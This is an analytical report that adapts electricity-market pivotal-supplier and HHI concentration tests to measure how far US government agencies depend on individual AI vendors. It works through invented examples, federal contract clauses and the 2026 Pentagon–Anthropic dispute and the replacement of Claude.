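A supplier that is not pivotal can still raise prices if its rivals' replacement supply is expensive. Suppose demand is 100 units and a supplier has 50 units that cost $40 each. Its rivals have 60 units that cost $50 each and another 50 that cost $200 each. The rivals can deliver 110 units in total, so the supplier's RSI is 1.1 and it is not pivotal.

If everyone bids at cost, the price is $50, and the supplier sells all 50 units for a profit of $500. If it bids $199 instead, the rivals' cheap plants sell their 60 units and the supplier sells the other 40, for a profit of $6,360. The expensive plants never run, and the $200 limit they put on the price does little to protect a buyer who would otherwise have paid $50. FERC's Delivered Price Test would flag this supplier, because the test's price limit excludes the expensive plants and reduces the RSI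 to 0.6.

Bushnell and colleagues, who advised California's grid operator as members of its Market Surveillance Committee, identified other rival supply whose usefulness a simple count of capacity overstates. Some plants are cheap to run but expensive to start, so nobody will start them for a small price rise. Others cannot deliver their power because a different transmission line is full.

Several companies can also raise the price together without any agreement, even though each passes the test alone. Perekhodtsev, Lave and Blumsack modelled this as a game between identical companies, each of which bids either its cost or the price cap. In their model, each company would like the others to bid high, because the high bidders lose sales while all the companies receive the higher price. In equilibrium, each company bids high some of the time, at random. If it takes two high bids to raise the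 price, two companies will sometimes make them in the same hour by chance.

They applied the model to California between June 2000 and June 2001, using the highest probability of a high price that it gives for each size of group:

| Companies needed to raise the price | Hours | Probability of a high price | Expected hours of high prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 1.00 | 612 |
| 2 | 1,285 | 0.62 | 797 |
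| 3 | 2,125 | 0.29 | 616 |
| 4 | 1,785 | 0.13 | 232 |
| 5 | 1,561 | 0.08 | 125 |
| 6 | 1,427 | 0.06 | 86 |

On these figures, about three-quarters of high-price hours would come when no single company was pivotal. The probabilities are upper limits, and the model assumes all companies are the same size and have no running costs. Even so, in the second half of 2000, actual prices were about as high as the model's maximum in hours when it took three to six companies to raise the price. The authors took this as a sign of tacit or real collusion, or of something the model leaves out.

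Removing three suppliers at once, as California and PJM do, is a crude way to correct for these problems, and it can be too strict. If all the suppliers have similar costs, and the rest could replace the two largest completely and most of the third, raising the price would be very difficult, but the market would still fail the test. Bushnell and colleagues judged the three-supplier test a reasonable balance and found no compelling reason to change it, but they could not determine whether its extra strictness corrects too much or too little for ignoring rivals' costs.

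## How can the tests be restated for AI vendors and government tasks?

An electricity regulator can add up the megawatts of every plant in a market because the plants all sell the same product. Governments use AI for very different jobs, and a model that drafts letters well may be useless for analysing satellite images. A test for AI vendors therefore has to start from a single task and count only the models that could do it in the time available.

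For vendor *i*, task *t* and time allowed *h*, the residual supply index (RSI) becomes:

RSI = (capacity of the other qualified vendors + *i*'s committed supply + fallback supply) ÷ the task's demand

As in electricity, the vendor is pivotal if its RSI is below 1. A vendor is qualified if its model is good enough for the task and authorised for the network where the task is done. Fallback supply consists of models that a government can run without any vendor's continuing consent. The main examples are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download.

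The formula adapts Newbery's RSI for generators with contracts, but nobody seems to have checked it against data. It removes only one vendor at a time and assumes that every other qualified vendor would take the work. Working out how many vendors would have to refuse together requires a separate calculation.

In the AI version of the tests, supply counts as committed only if the vendor cannot stop it. In electricity, committed supply also includes output sold at a fixed price, because such contracts weaken the incentive to withhold. A fixed-price contract is a poor guide to whether an AI vendor will stop supplying, because the vendor may refuse a use on principle rather than to get a higher price.

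### An illustrative case

Suppose an agency has to analyse ten large batches of documents a day on a secure network. Three vendors and one open-weight model could do the work. The numbers are invented.

| | Good enough? | Authorised for the network? | Capacity (batches a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Vendor B | Yes | In six months | 30 |
| Vendor C | No | Yes | 25 |
| Open-weight model | No | Yes | 8 |

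If A withdraws today, the agency has no other supplier that meets its standard, so A's RSI is 0. In six months B will have its authorisation and could handle three times the required work, which gives A an RSI of 3.0. If the agency accepts a lower standard today, it can use C and the open-weight model, which together can process 33 batches a day, and A's RSI is 3.3. If A has irrevocably handed over the means to process ten batches a day, its RSI today is 1.0 even at the original standard.

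| Standard and time allowed | Other qualified vendors | A's committed supply | Fallback supply | A's RSI | Is A pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard, today | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Original standard, in six months | 30 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | No |
| Lower standard, today | 25 | 0 | 8 | 3.3 | No |
| Original standard, today, after A's handover | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | No |

A claim that a vendor is pivotal is meaningful only if it specifies the task, the standard and the time allowed. Two people who assume different conditions can disagree about whether the government depends on A and both be right. When Emil Michael worried about a model refusing in the middle of a military operation, the time allowed was minutes or hours, which is too short for B to replace A. A budget officer planning next year's contracts could look at the same vendors and find no dependence.

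The RSI of 1.0 leaves no margin. If demand rises by a tenth, to 11 batches, the index falls to 0.91 and A is pivotal again. Most electricity monitors would want an RSI of at least 1.1, but nobody knows what margin would be right for AI.

Supply and demand also have to refer to the same date. B's 30 batches are three times today's demand of ten, but government use of AI could grow a lot in six months. If the agency needs 35 batches a day by then, A's RSI will be 0.86, not 3.0.

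### Who is good enough, and who is allowed?

To decide whether a model is good enough, an agency would set a pass mark in advance and test each model on a sample of the real work, inside the software its staff use. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, has written a new contract clause for purchases of large language models that could help. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Those factors could presumably include performance on a given task.

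The pass mark is the easiest part of the index to manipulate. An agency that wants to keep buying from A can raise it until only A passes, and one that wants to look independent can lower it until an open-weight model passes. It would be sensible to publish the RSI at two or three pass marks so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. A pass mark also treats a model that barely passes as equal to one that is far better.

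The formula gives a misleading result if no model is good enough for the task. Every vendor's RSI is then 0, but no vendor has leverage, because none has anything useful to withhold. An analyst should therefore check that the vendors together can do the task before removing any of them, and should calculate the index only for qualified vendors.

Authorisation depends on the network, so the same company can count as a supplier for one task and not for another. In late February, Connaughton, Karalis and colleagues (2026) reported in *First Take*, a briefing from the consultancy Gartner, that OpenAI had agreed to unclassified military use and was open to intelligence work. They also reported that xAI was extending its Grok model into both unclassified and classified Pentagon networks. On that description, OpenAI would have belonged in an index for routine office work but not in one for classified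 work with a short time allowed.

Purchasing rules can disqualify a model too. The first draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited foreign AI systems and any components made or controlled by non-US entities. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that in June the agency replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States. Under the final version, contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. Models whose developers publish only the weights get no such exception, according to Will.

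These rules matter most for fallback supply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) reported that the leading open reasoning models came mainly from Chinese institutions. A government that bars such models has less fallback supply and depends more on its domestic vendors. If the open-weight model in the example were Chinese and the agency could not use it, A's RSI at the lower standard would fall from 3.3 to 2.5, which would make no practical difference. If C did not exist, however, losing the model would matter, because A's RSI would fall from 0.8 to 0.

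Grogan's main argument about fallback supply is that a government holding a model's weights "commands the capability on its own terms", since no vendor can withdraw it by changing its policies. That is a good reason to give such models their own term in the formula. Grogan also claims that open models have caught up with the best commercial ones, but the argument about control does not depend on that. Holding the weights secures a supply only for tasks that the model does well enough to meet the pass mark, which has to be checked for each task.

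### Computing capacity

A company can copy a model at almost no cost, but each copy needs specialised chips to run on. A vendor's capacity for work on a secure network includes only the chips that network can use. A vendor with an enormous public service may therefore have very little capacity for a classified task.

Vendors usually measure use in tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that federal agencies will get 40% off token-based usage of Claude. Tokens are convenient for billing but a poor unit for the index, because models need different numbers of them to do the same job. Suppose A's chips can process 2 billion tokens a day and its model uses 50 million per batch, so A can finish 40 batches a day. B's chips can process 3 billion tokens a day, but its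 model uses 100 million per batch, so B can finish only 30.

capacity = tokens the available chips can process in a day ÷ tokens needed per finished batch

The tokens needed per batch should include failed attempts and any checking the model has to do, since a cheap model that needs three tries may use more computing than an expensive model that needs one.

Adding up the vendors' capacities can count the same chips twice, because AI developers rent much of their computing from a few cloud companies. Grogan describes one group built around Microsoft and OpenAI, and another in which Amazon and Google both support Anthropic. If two vendors plan to use the same secure data centre, they cannot both run at their maximum at the same time. FERC corrected a similar mistake about transmission lines in 2004.

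Shared chips can also help the buyer. When an AI vendor withdraws, the cloud company may be able to give the chips that vendor used to a rival, whereas a generator that withdraws takes its power plants with it. The index should therefore use the capacity that rivals would have after the withdrawal, which may be larger than what they have now. An open-weight model adds to fallback supply only if there are chips to run it on. If every qualified vendor for a task uses the same secure cloud, the cloud company is also pivotal, and an analyst should test it as a separate supplier.

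### How much does the government need?

Demand should be the amount of work that would go undone without a model. If analysts could process three of the ten daily batches by hand, demand would be seven. Records of past use are the obvious starting point for estimating demand, but they can overstate or understate it. Staff use a cheap tool for many things they could easily do without, and a discount with no minimum purchase encourages them to. An agency that rations access will record less use than it needs.

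Electricity regulators look at the peak hour because an average hides shortages. An average would also hide shortages in tasks that surge in an emergency. An agency that processes 10 batches on a normal day might need to process 60 in a crisis. A's RSI would then be only 0.5, even with B authorised.

Outsiders will seldom have these figures. The vendor knows how many tokens the agency used, and the agency knows what it used them for. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the final GSA clause protects records that would reveal nonpublic activities or workloads. That is reasonable for secret work, but it means an outside analyst can rarely tell an RSI of 0.9 from one of 1.1. The analyst can often find out whether any other qualified vendor exists. If none does and there is no committed or fallback supply, the RSI is 0 whatever the demand.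 If one does, the analyst still needs to know its capacity to calculate the RSI.

### The time allowed for switching

Replacement time is the time a government needs to move a task from one vendor to another. The time allowed is how long the government can wait. A rival counts as supply only if the replacement time is no longer than the time allowed.

Replacement time includes more than authorisation. The agency also has to connect the new model to its software, rewrite instructions that staff had tuned for the old one, and check the results. For example, B's authorisation might take six months and this other work two. Replacement then takes six months if the work can be done during authorisation, and eight if it has to wait. In the second case, B isn't ready within six months, so A's RSI with six months allowed is 0 instead of 3.0.

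Preparation can shorten the time needed to switch. Connaughton and colleagues advise organisations to put a software layer between their applications and the models so that they can swap models with little disruption. The first GSA draft would have required vendors to use open data formats and standard interfaces and provide tools for moving the government's data to another system. It would also have required them to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days of access to both the old and new versions before replacing a major version of a model. Moving to another company's model will probably take longer than 30 days, because more than the model changes.

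An RSI that will reach 3.0 in six months does little to help an agency that cannot wait. If A stops today, the agency must either leave the work undone until B is authorised or accept C's mistakes. A's leverage depends on how much harm that interruption would cause, and it shrinks as B's authorisation gets closer. The government would therefore benefit from speeding up the authorisation, while A would benefit from a delay.

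A notice period would deal with most of this. If A had to give six months' notice and keep working during that time, its supply would be committed until B was ready. For this agency, that would be as valuable as a permanent right to use A's model, if B got its authorisation on time.

### Irrevocable rights in federal contracts

The US government has tried to turn vendors' supply into committed supply through contract terms. GSA's first draft clause, released on 6 March 2026, would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a vendor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, and it would have overridden any conflicting policy or commercial agreement.

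Read literally, the draft would have committed A's supply for every lawful task, including those A objected to. An analyst would have good reasons to count less of that supply as committed. The licence would have ended with the contract, so it would have committed no supply after that. The draft also let the vendor and the agency change the licence for an individual order, so an analyst would have to read the order as well as the standard clause.

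The licence also would not have guaranteed that the model did the work. The draft expressly did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor might have to remove a filter or change its terms of service. But if training had made the model itself refuse certain requests, the government could have a legal right to use it and still be unable to complete the task.

A right to use a model also does not guarantee how much an agency can use it, because it does not reserve any chips. A vendor without guaranteed sales has little reason to keep chips idle for the government, so even an agency with an irrevocable licence could have to wait. An analyst would want a contract that reserves capacity for ten batches a day before counting ten batches a day as committed.

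Having the weights would put the government in a much stronger position than a licence to use a model that the vendor still runs. In a dispute, a vendor that controls the service could switch it off and argue about damages later. If the government had the weights, the software and enough chips of its own, the vendor could stop sending updates but could not stop the work. The 1.0 in the example assumes this kind of handover, which GSA has not asked for. The first draft let vendors keep ownership of their base models, and Crowell & Moring note that the June draft expressly excused them from disclosing weights.

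The June draft also narrowed the licence. It was still irrevocable, but it covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, according to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). This makes a very large difference if a vendor objects to particular uses. Suppose A has agreed to analyse documents but refuses to help with surveillance. Under the March wording, A would have counted towards committed supply for both tasks, but under the June wording it counts only for document analysis, which it was willing to do anyway. The June licence would still protect the agency if A changed its mind halfway through the contract.

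GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its normal purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking. Wiley confirms that the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. Will's account of the final text does not mention the licence, so it is safer to treat the irrevocable wording as a proposal than as a right the government now has. The clause does not add to committed supply for tasks that an agency buys under contracts without it.

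Tough terms can also reduce supply by driving vendors away. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the changes but warned that parts of the final clause "could hamper technology companies from participating". If terms like these kept B out of the market, A's RSI in six months would be 0 instead of 3.0. The government would have a firmer hold on A but would have lost B as an alternative. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of A's supply the terms actually commit.

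### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is a Cold War law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. It also lets the president finance production needed for national defence. The law came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

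An order that only moved the government to the front of the queue would commit A's capacity for uses that A already accepts. That would help in a chip shortage but not in a dispute over refused uses. A's capacity would count as committed supply for a task that A refuses only if the order overrode A's conditions. Connaughton and colleagues thought that the Act could compel Anthropic to lift its restrictions whatever its contract said. They added that the Pentagon would have to defend this use of the law, and that Anthropic's possible objections included being unable to reliably perform the new terms.

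The index depends on whether the objection about reliability is correct. Amodei had said that current technology could not safely and reliably support some uses, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If that is true of a task, no order can create supply for it, because the model is not good enough. If it is false and the order survives a court challenge, the vendor's supply becomes committed, up to the quantity ordered.

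An analyst should show those two outcomes separately. In the example, a valid order for ten batches a day would give A an RSI of 1.0, and a failed one would leave it at 0. If the chances were even, counting the average of five batches and reporting 0.5 would describe neither outcome. Even an order that the courts eventually upheld might come too late to count, because the case could take longer than the time allowed.

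The government was still using the Act in 2026, though for other purposes. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported in June that the president had invoked it to rebuild munitions stocks after the war with Iran. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described payments for energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have made the law a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries.

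In January 2024 the Biden administration was using the Act to make AI developers report the results of their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). These reports show officials what a model can do but do not let them run it, so they add nothing to committed supply. Neither do subsidies for missiles or pipelines. The Act may make a vendor more willing to negotiate, but the Act's entry in the formula stays at zero until the government issues an order the vendor must obey.

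Connaughton and colleagues report that in February the administration ordered federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic, and gave some of them, including the Pentagon, six months to phase out its products. A ban like that removes one of the alternatives that limit the other vendors' leverage over the government. In the example, once B is authorised, its RSI is 4.0 because A could replace it. If the government then bans A, B's RSI falls to 0 at the original standard.

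## What do market share and HHI say about frontier AI developers?

Outsiders can rarely calculate an RSI for a government task, but market shares are much easier to get. By the standards of US merger policy, most published figures show high concentration among frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models. But the surveys differ on which company leads, and they cover businesses rather than government agencies.

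### The 1,800 line

US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines presumes that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. Five equal firms exceed that threshold, so a market needs at least six firms to stay below it. The agencies used 1,800 from 1982, raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023.

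The line still applies. In February 2025 the heads of both antitrust agencies told their staff to keep applying the 2023 guidelines, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in July, confirms that they still shape merger review. But the guidelines assess mergers, not whether a buyer depends on a particular seller.

### Business sales

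The most recent spending figures, from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), cover what businesses pay to connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). In September 2026 Anthropic had 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%.

HHI of the three named developers = 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067

The other 5% would add 25 points if one company held all of it and fewer if several shared it, so the full HHI is between 4,067 and 4,092. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, also squares only the named shares to get a lower bound. Menlo's shares for 2025 were 40%, 27% and 21%, which give an HHI between 2,770 and 2,914. The HHI therefore rose by more than 1,100 points in a year.

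Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Its report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, according to the Chinese business press article *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

*Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%, while Menlo's figure for 2025 was 27%. The firm is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out. The executives expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which would give an HHI of at least 3,457.

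The two surveys cover different companies and different kinds of spending, which may explain much of the gap, but each comes from an investor in the company it ranks first. The disagreement may matter little to an antitrust lawyer, because both surveys show a highly concentrated market, but it is a serious problem for a government that wants to know which vendors could hurt it by refusing to supply.

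The trend is also disputed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated that the HHI for paid use of language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the latest figure "moderately concentrated", but that label depends on the 2,500 threshold, which the agencies had abandoned more than two years earlier. The paper's data section describes prices and training costs but gives no source for the market shares, so Menlo's figures are easier to assess.

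Counting customers instead of dollars gives a lower HHI. In an August survey that Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 162 companies named the main platform on which they build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 1,770, just under the 1,800 line. The full HHI is probably above 1,800, because it would stay below only if the other 52 companies were spread over almost 40 platforms.

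The lowest figure, an HHI of about 360 for AI models, comes from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and is equivalent to 28 equal firms. It is based on the number of business relationships, regardless of their value. Revenue shares would probably give a higher figure, according to the paper.

| Market and measure | Leader | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic, 55% | 4,067–4,092 |
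| API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770–2,914 |
| Large companies' model spending, executives' forecast for 2026 (a16z) | OpenAI, 53% | 3,457–3,578 |
| Paid use of language models, early 2026 (Du) | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | OpenAI, 33% | At least 1,770 |
| Number of supply relationships (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*) | – | About 360 |

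Measured market share even depends on the sales channel. On 30 November, Google's models took in more money than Anthropic's on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). That was one day on one service, but Google had only 9% in Menlo's survey.

### Government sales and classified networks

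Government purchases are harder to measure. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, notes that governments disclose these purchases less often than projects to build their own models, and often keep contract details confidential.

Spending can also be a misleading measure of how much an agency relies on a vendor. Suppose two vendors with the same list price each do half of an agency's work, and one gives the 40% discount that federal agencies get on Claude. That vendor would receive only 37.5% of the agency's spending.

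An HHI for all government sales would also combine tasks that need different models. If four vendors split those sales 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% (invented figures), the HHI is 3,000. A classified network with one authorised model has an HHI of 10,000, even if dozens of companies compete for the rest of the government's business.

When the government authorises a second model for that network, an HHI calculated from use stays at 10,000 until someone uses that model. But the first vendor's RSI may rise above 1 on the day of authorisation, if the second model is good enough and has enough chips to run on.

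Concentration varies by task in the commercial market too. Lu and colleagues found in OpenRouter data for 2025 that a few developers dominated some uses, including translation, programming, and legal and health questions.

### Is it the index or the market definition?

Defining the market by task improves the HHI as well, so the RSI should not get all the credit. The illustrative agency with ten batches of documents a day shows how much each change contributes. The HHIs in this table use shares of capacity:

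| Models counted | HHI | Vendor A's RSI |
|---|---|---|
| All four, whether or not they qualify | 3,006 | 6.3 |
| Those that qualify today (A alone) | 10,000 | 0 |
| Those that will qualify in six months (A and B) | 5,102 | 3.0 |

In the first row, the RSI is the more misleading of the two measures. It implies that the agency would still have six times the capacity it needs without A, but none of the other three models can do the job today. Counting only qualified models corrects both measures, so an analyst who used the HHI but defined the market carefully would spot the agency's dependence on A.

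The two measures give different results in the last row. Either vendor could do all the work alone, but the HHI is still nearly three times the 1,800 threshold. With two vendors, it cannot fall below 5,000, however much spare capacity they have. An agency that relied on the threshold would need at least six vendors for every task, although two such vendors are enough to protect it if either one refuses.

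The gap can be much wider when shares measure use instead of capacity. Suppose an agency needs 100 jobs a day and splits them 99 to 1 between two qualified vendors. The HHI is 99² + 1² = 9,802, close to that of a monopoly. But if the small vendor can expand from 1 job a day to 100 overnight, and the agency can wait that long, the large vendor has an RSI of 1.0 and is not pivotal.

Such an expansion is more plausible for an AI model than for a power plant, but it takes a hundred times as much computing power. If the small vendor can find enough chips for only 50 jobs, the large vendor's RSI is 0.5 and the agency depends on the large vendor after all.

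If the large vendor in the example is already working at its limit of 99 jobs a day, the small vendor's RSI is 0.99, which makes it pivotal even though it does only 1% of the work. The large vendor, which does the other 99%, is not pivotal if the small vendor can expand enough to replace it. Without the small vendor, the agency would miss only one job a day, which may not matter much, but it would also lose its protection against the large vendor.

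Many businesses already have a second vendor. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of the US businesses using the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. At least 28.6%, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. Because the groups overlap, squaring these percentages would not give a valid HHI. A company that already has an account with a second developer can probably switch faster, but the figures do not show whether either developer could take over all of the work.

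Market shares can also be low when a buyer depends heavily on one vendor. Suppose ten vendors each have 10% of an agency's AI spending. The HHI is 1,000, well below the threshold, and each vendor's share is half the 20% at which FERC would suspect market power. But only one of the ten models can translate a rare language accurately enough for the agency's intelligence reports. If there is no committed or fallback supply, that vendor's RSI for the translation task is 0. The task may account for a tiny part of the agency's budget, so the dependence would not show up in the spending data.

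Defining the market more narrowly solves this second problem, because an HHI for the translation task alone would be 10,000. It does not solve the 99-to-1 problem, where the market is already a single task and the HHI is still misleading. Solving that problem requires a measure that compares the remaining vendor's capacity with demand.

A similar problem appears in real data on open-weight models. According to 岳, 61% of US companies' spending on open models went to Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. DeepSeek had 15%, GLM 11%, Llama 7% and Qwen 3%. These shares give an HHI of at least 4,125, almost the same as the HHI for all API spending. But Moonshot cannot take Kimi away from companies that run the weights on their own chips.

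Revenue also understates how important open models are as a fallback. In Menlo's data, they accounted for 19% of businesses' token use but only 4% of spending, because they are so cheap.

### Why keep the share measures?

The best reason to keep market share and HHI is that people outside government can calculate them. Market share can be estimated from a survey or a set of invoices, while calculating an RSI requires figures that may be secret. Where even shares are hard to measure, the merger guidelines let the antitrust agencies count significant competitors instead. The equivalent for a government task would be a count of qualified vendors. That count doesn't show whether the vendors have enough capacity, but it does identify the most dangerous case, a single qualified vendor.

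Shares can also give an earlier warning than the pivotal test. Suppose two vendors can each handle all of an agency's work. If the larger one's share rises from 60% to 80% and then 95%, its RSI may not change. But the smaller vendor earns less each year from a secure service that is expensive to maintain, and it may eventually shut the service down. The RSI then drops to 0, when it is too late for the agency to do much about it. Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40% to 55% in a year, and a share measure detects that kind of change while alternatives still exist.

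We can use the same figures to roughly estimate the effect of a ban. If every business in Menlo's data stopped buying from Anthropic and split its spending among the other developers in proportion to their current shares, OpenAI would have 69% of the market and the HHI would be at least 5,146. A government that banned a large vendor would probably also see its spending become more concentrated, but by how much would depend on its own purchases.

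FERC kept its 20% share screen partly to catch large sellers that pass the pivotal test. OpenAI would fail such a screen on both Menlo's 2026 figures and Marshall's, but Anthropic would fail only on Menlo's and Google only on Marshall's. Because the result depends on the survey, the screen cannot settle which vendor has leverage. The comparison is also loose, since FERC measures uncommitted capacity, not spending or customers.

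A failure does not prove market power either. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, which would be surprising if the leading developers could charge whatever they liked. Some of that fall may reflect lower costs or a shift to cheaper models. In Du's data, the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while the prices of the most expensive models followed no clear trend. Government tasks that need the best models may therefore benefit much less from price competition than an average suggests.

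## Was Anthropic indispensable to the Pentagon's classified work?

Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks in early 2026, and the Pentagon took about seven months to replace it. No rival could have taken over the work immediately. But Anthropic had no technical way to switch off the copies already installed there, so the Pentagon depended much more on the model than on Anthropic's continued consent.

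### Four contracts, one model

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded $200 million contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Defense One (2026). Measured by those awards, the market had four equal firms and an HHI of 2,500. But only one vendor supplied the classified networks, so the HHI there was 10,000.

Anthropic had a long head start in classified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that Claude was the first frontier model to run on classified government networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Department cleared it for Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A rival new to defence work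 might have needed as long, although one with experience could presumably move faster.

In March, Anthropic was still the only company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. OpenAI had announced a deal by then, but its model was not yet running there.

Officials gave different accounts of the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. In mid-February, one official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals "are just behind" in specialised government applications (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors to choose from. In September, Emil Michael said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model",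 which he called a mistake. Hegseth was bargaining, so he had a reason to understate the dependence. Michael had a reason to exaggerate it because he was defending a new policy of using several vendors. The mid-February concession is the most convincing of the three because it weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position.

### The dispute and the courts

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for everyday AI use. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude there. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On surveillance, Dario Amodei argued that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. The Pentagon said the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic was worried about.

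At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat to compel supply is some evidence that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic, since a buyer with a good substitute has little reason to force a particular company to sell. On 27 February President Trump announced the government-wide ban, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

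Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, with opposite results. A judge in San Francisco blocked them on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to pause the designation (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)) and ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). In October, 17 former officials urged the full court to rehear the case. They argued that the ruling would govern how the Pentagon may treat every defence contractor, because Congress had given that court exclusive jurisdiction over such designations.

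The Pentagon could still continue replacing Claude during the litigation, because the San Francisco judge had expressly left it free to move to other providers by lawful means.

### Seven months to replace one model

The six-month phase-out would have ended on 27 August. In a memo of 6 March (the court dates it 5 March), the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (by 2 September). Commanders were to start with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence.

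On 17 March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 2 April, Davies issued a second memo that restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to 29 September.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break |
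|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 |
| 6 March | First removal memo, with a deadline of 2 September | 7 |
| 2 April | Second memo, with a deadline of 29 September | 34 |
| 8 June | Tests of replacement models under way | 101 |
| 10 September | Michael puts the transition at about 90% | 195 |
| 29 September | Final deadline | 214 |
| 5 October | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

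The later deadline does not necessarily mean that Claude was harder to remove than the Pentagon expected. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Davies issued the second memo a week after the San Francisco judge blocked that designation, so the Pentagon may simply have wanted an order that did not rest on it.

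Bureaucracy also accounts for some of the seven months. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn the April memo into its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory then wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. The Pentagon would presumably have moved faster if it had lost Claude in the middle of a war, so the seven months are a poor guide to how fast it could have replaced Claude in an emergency.

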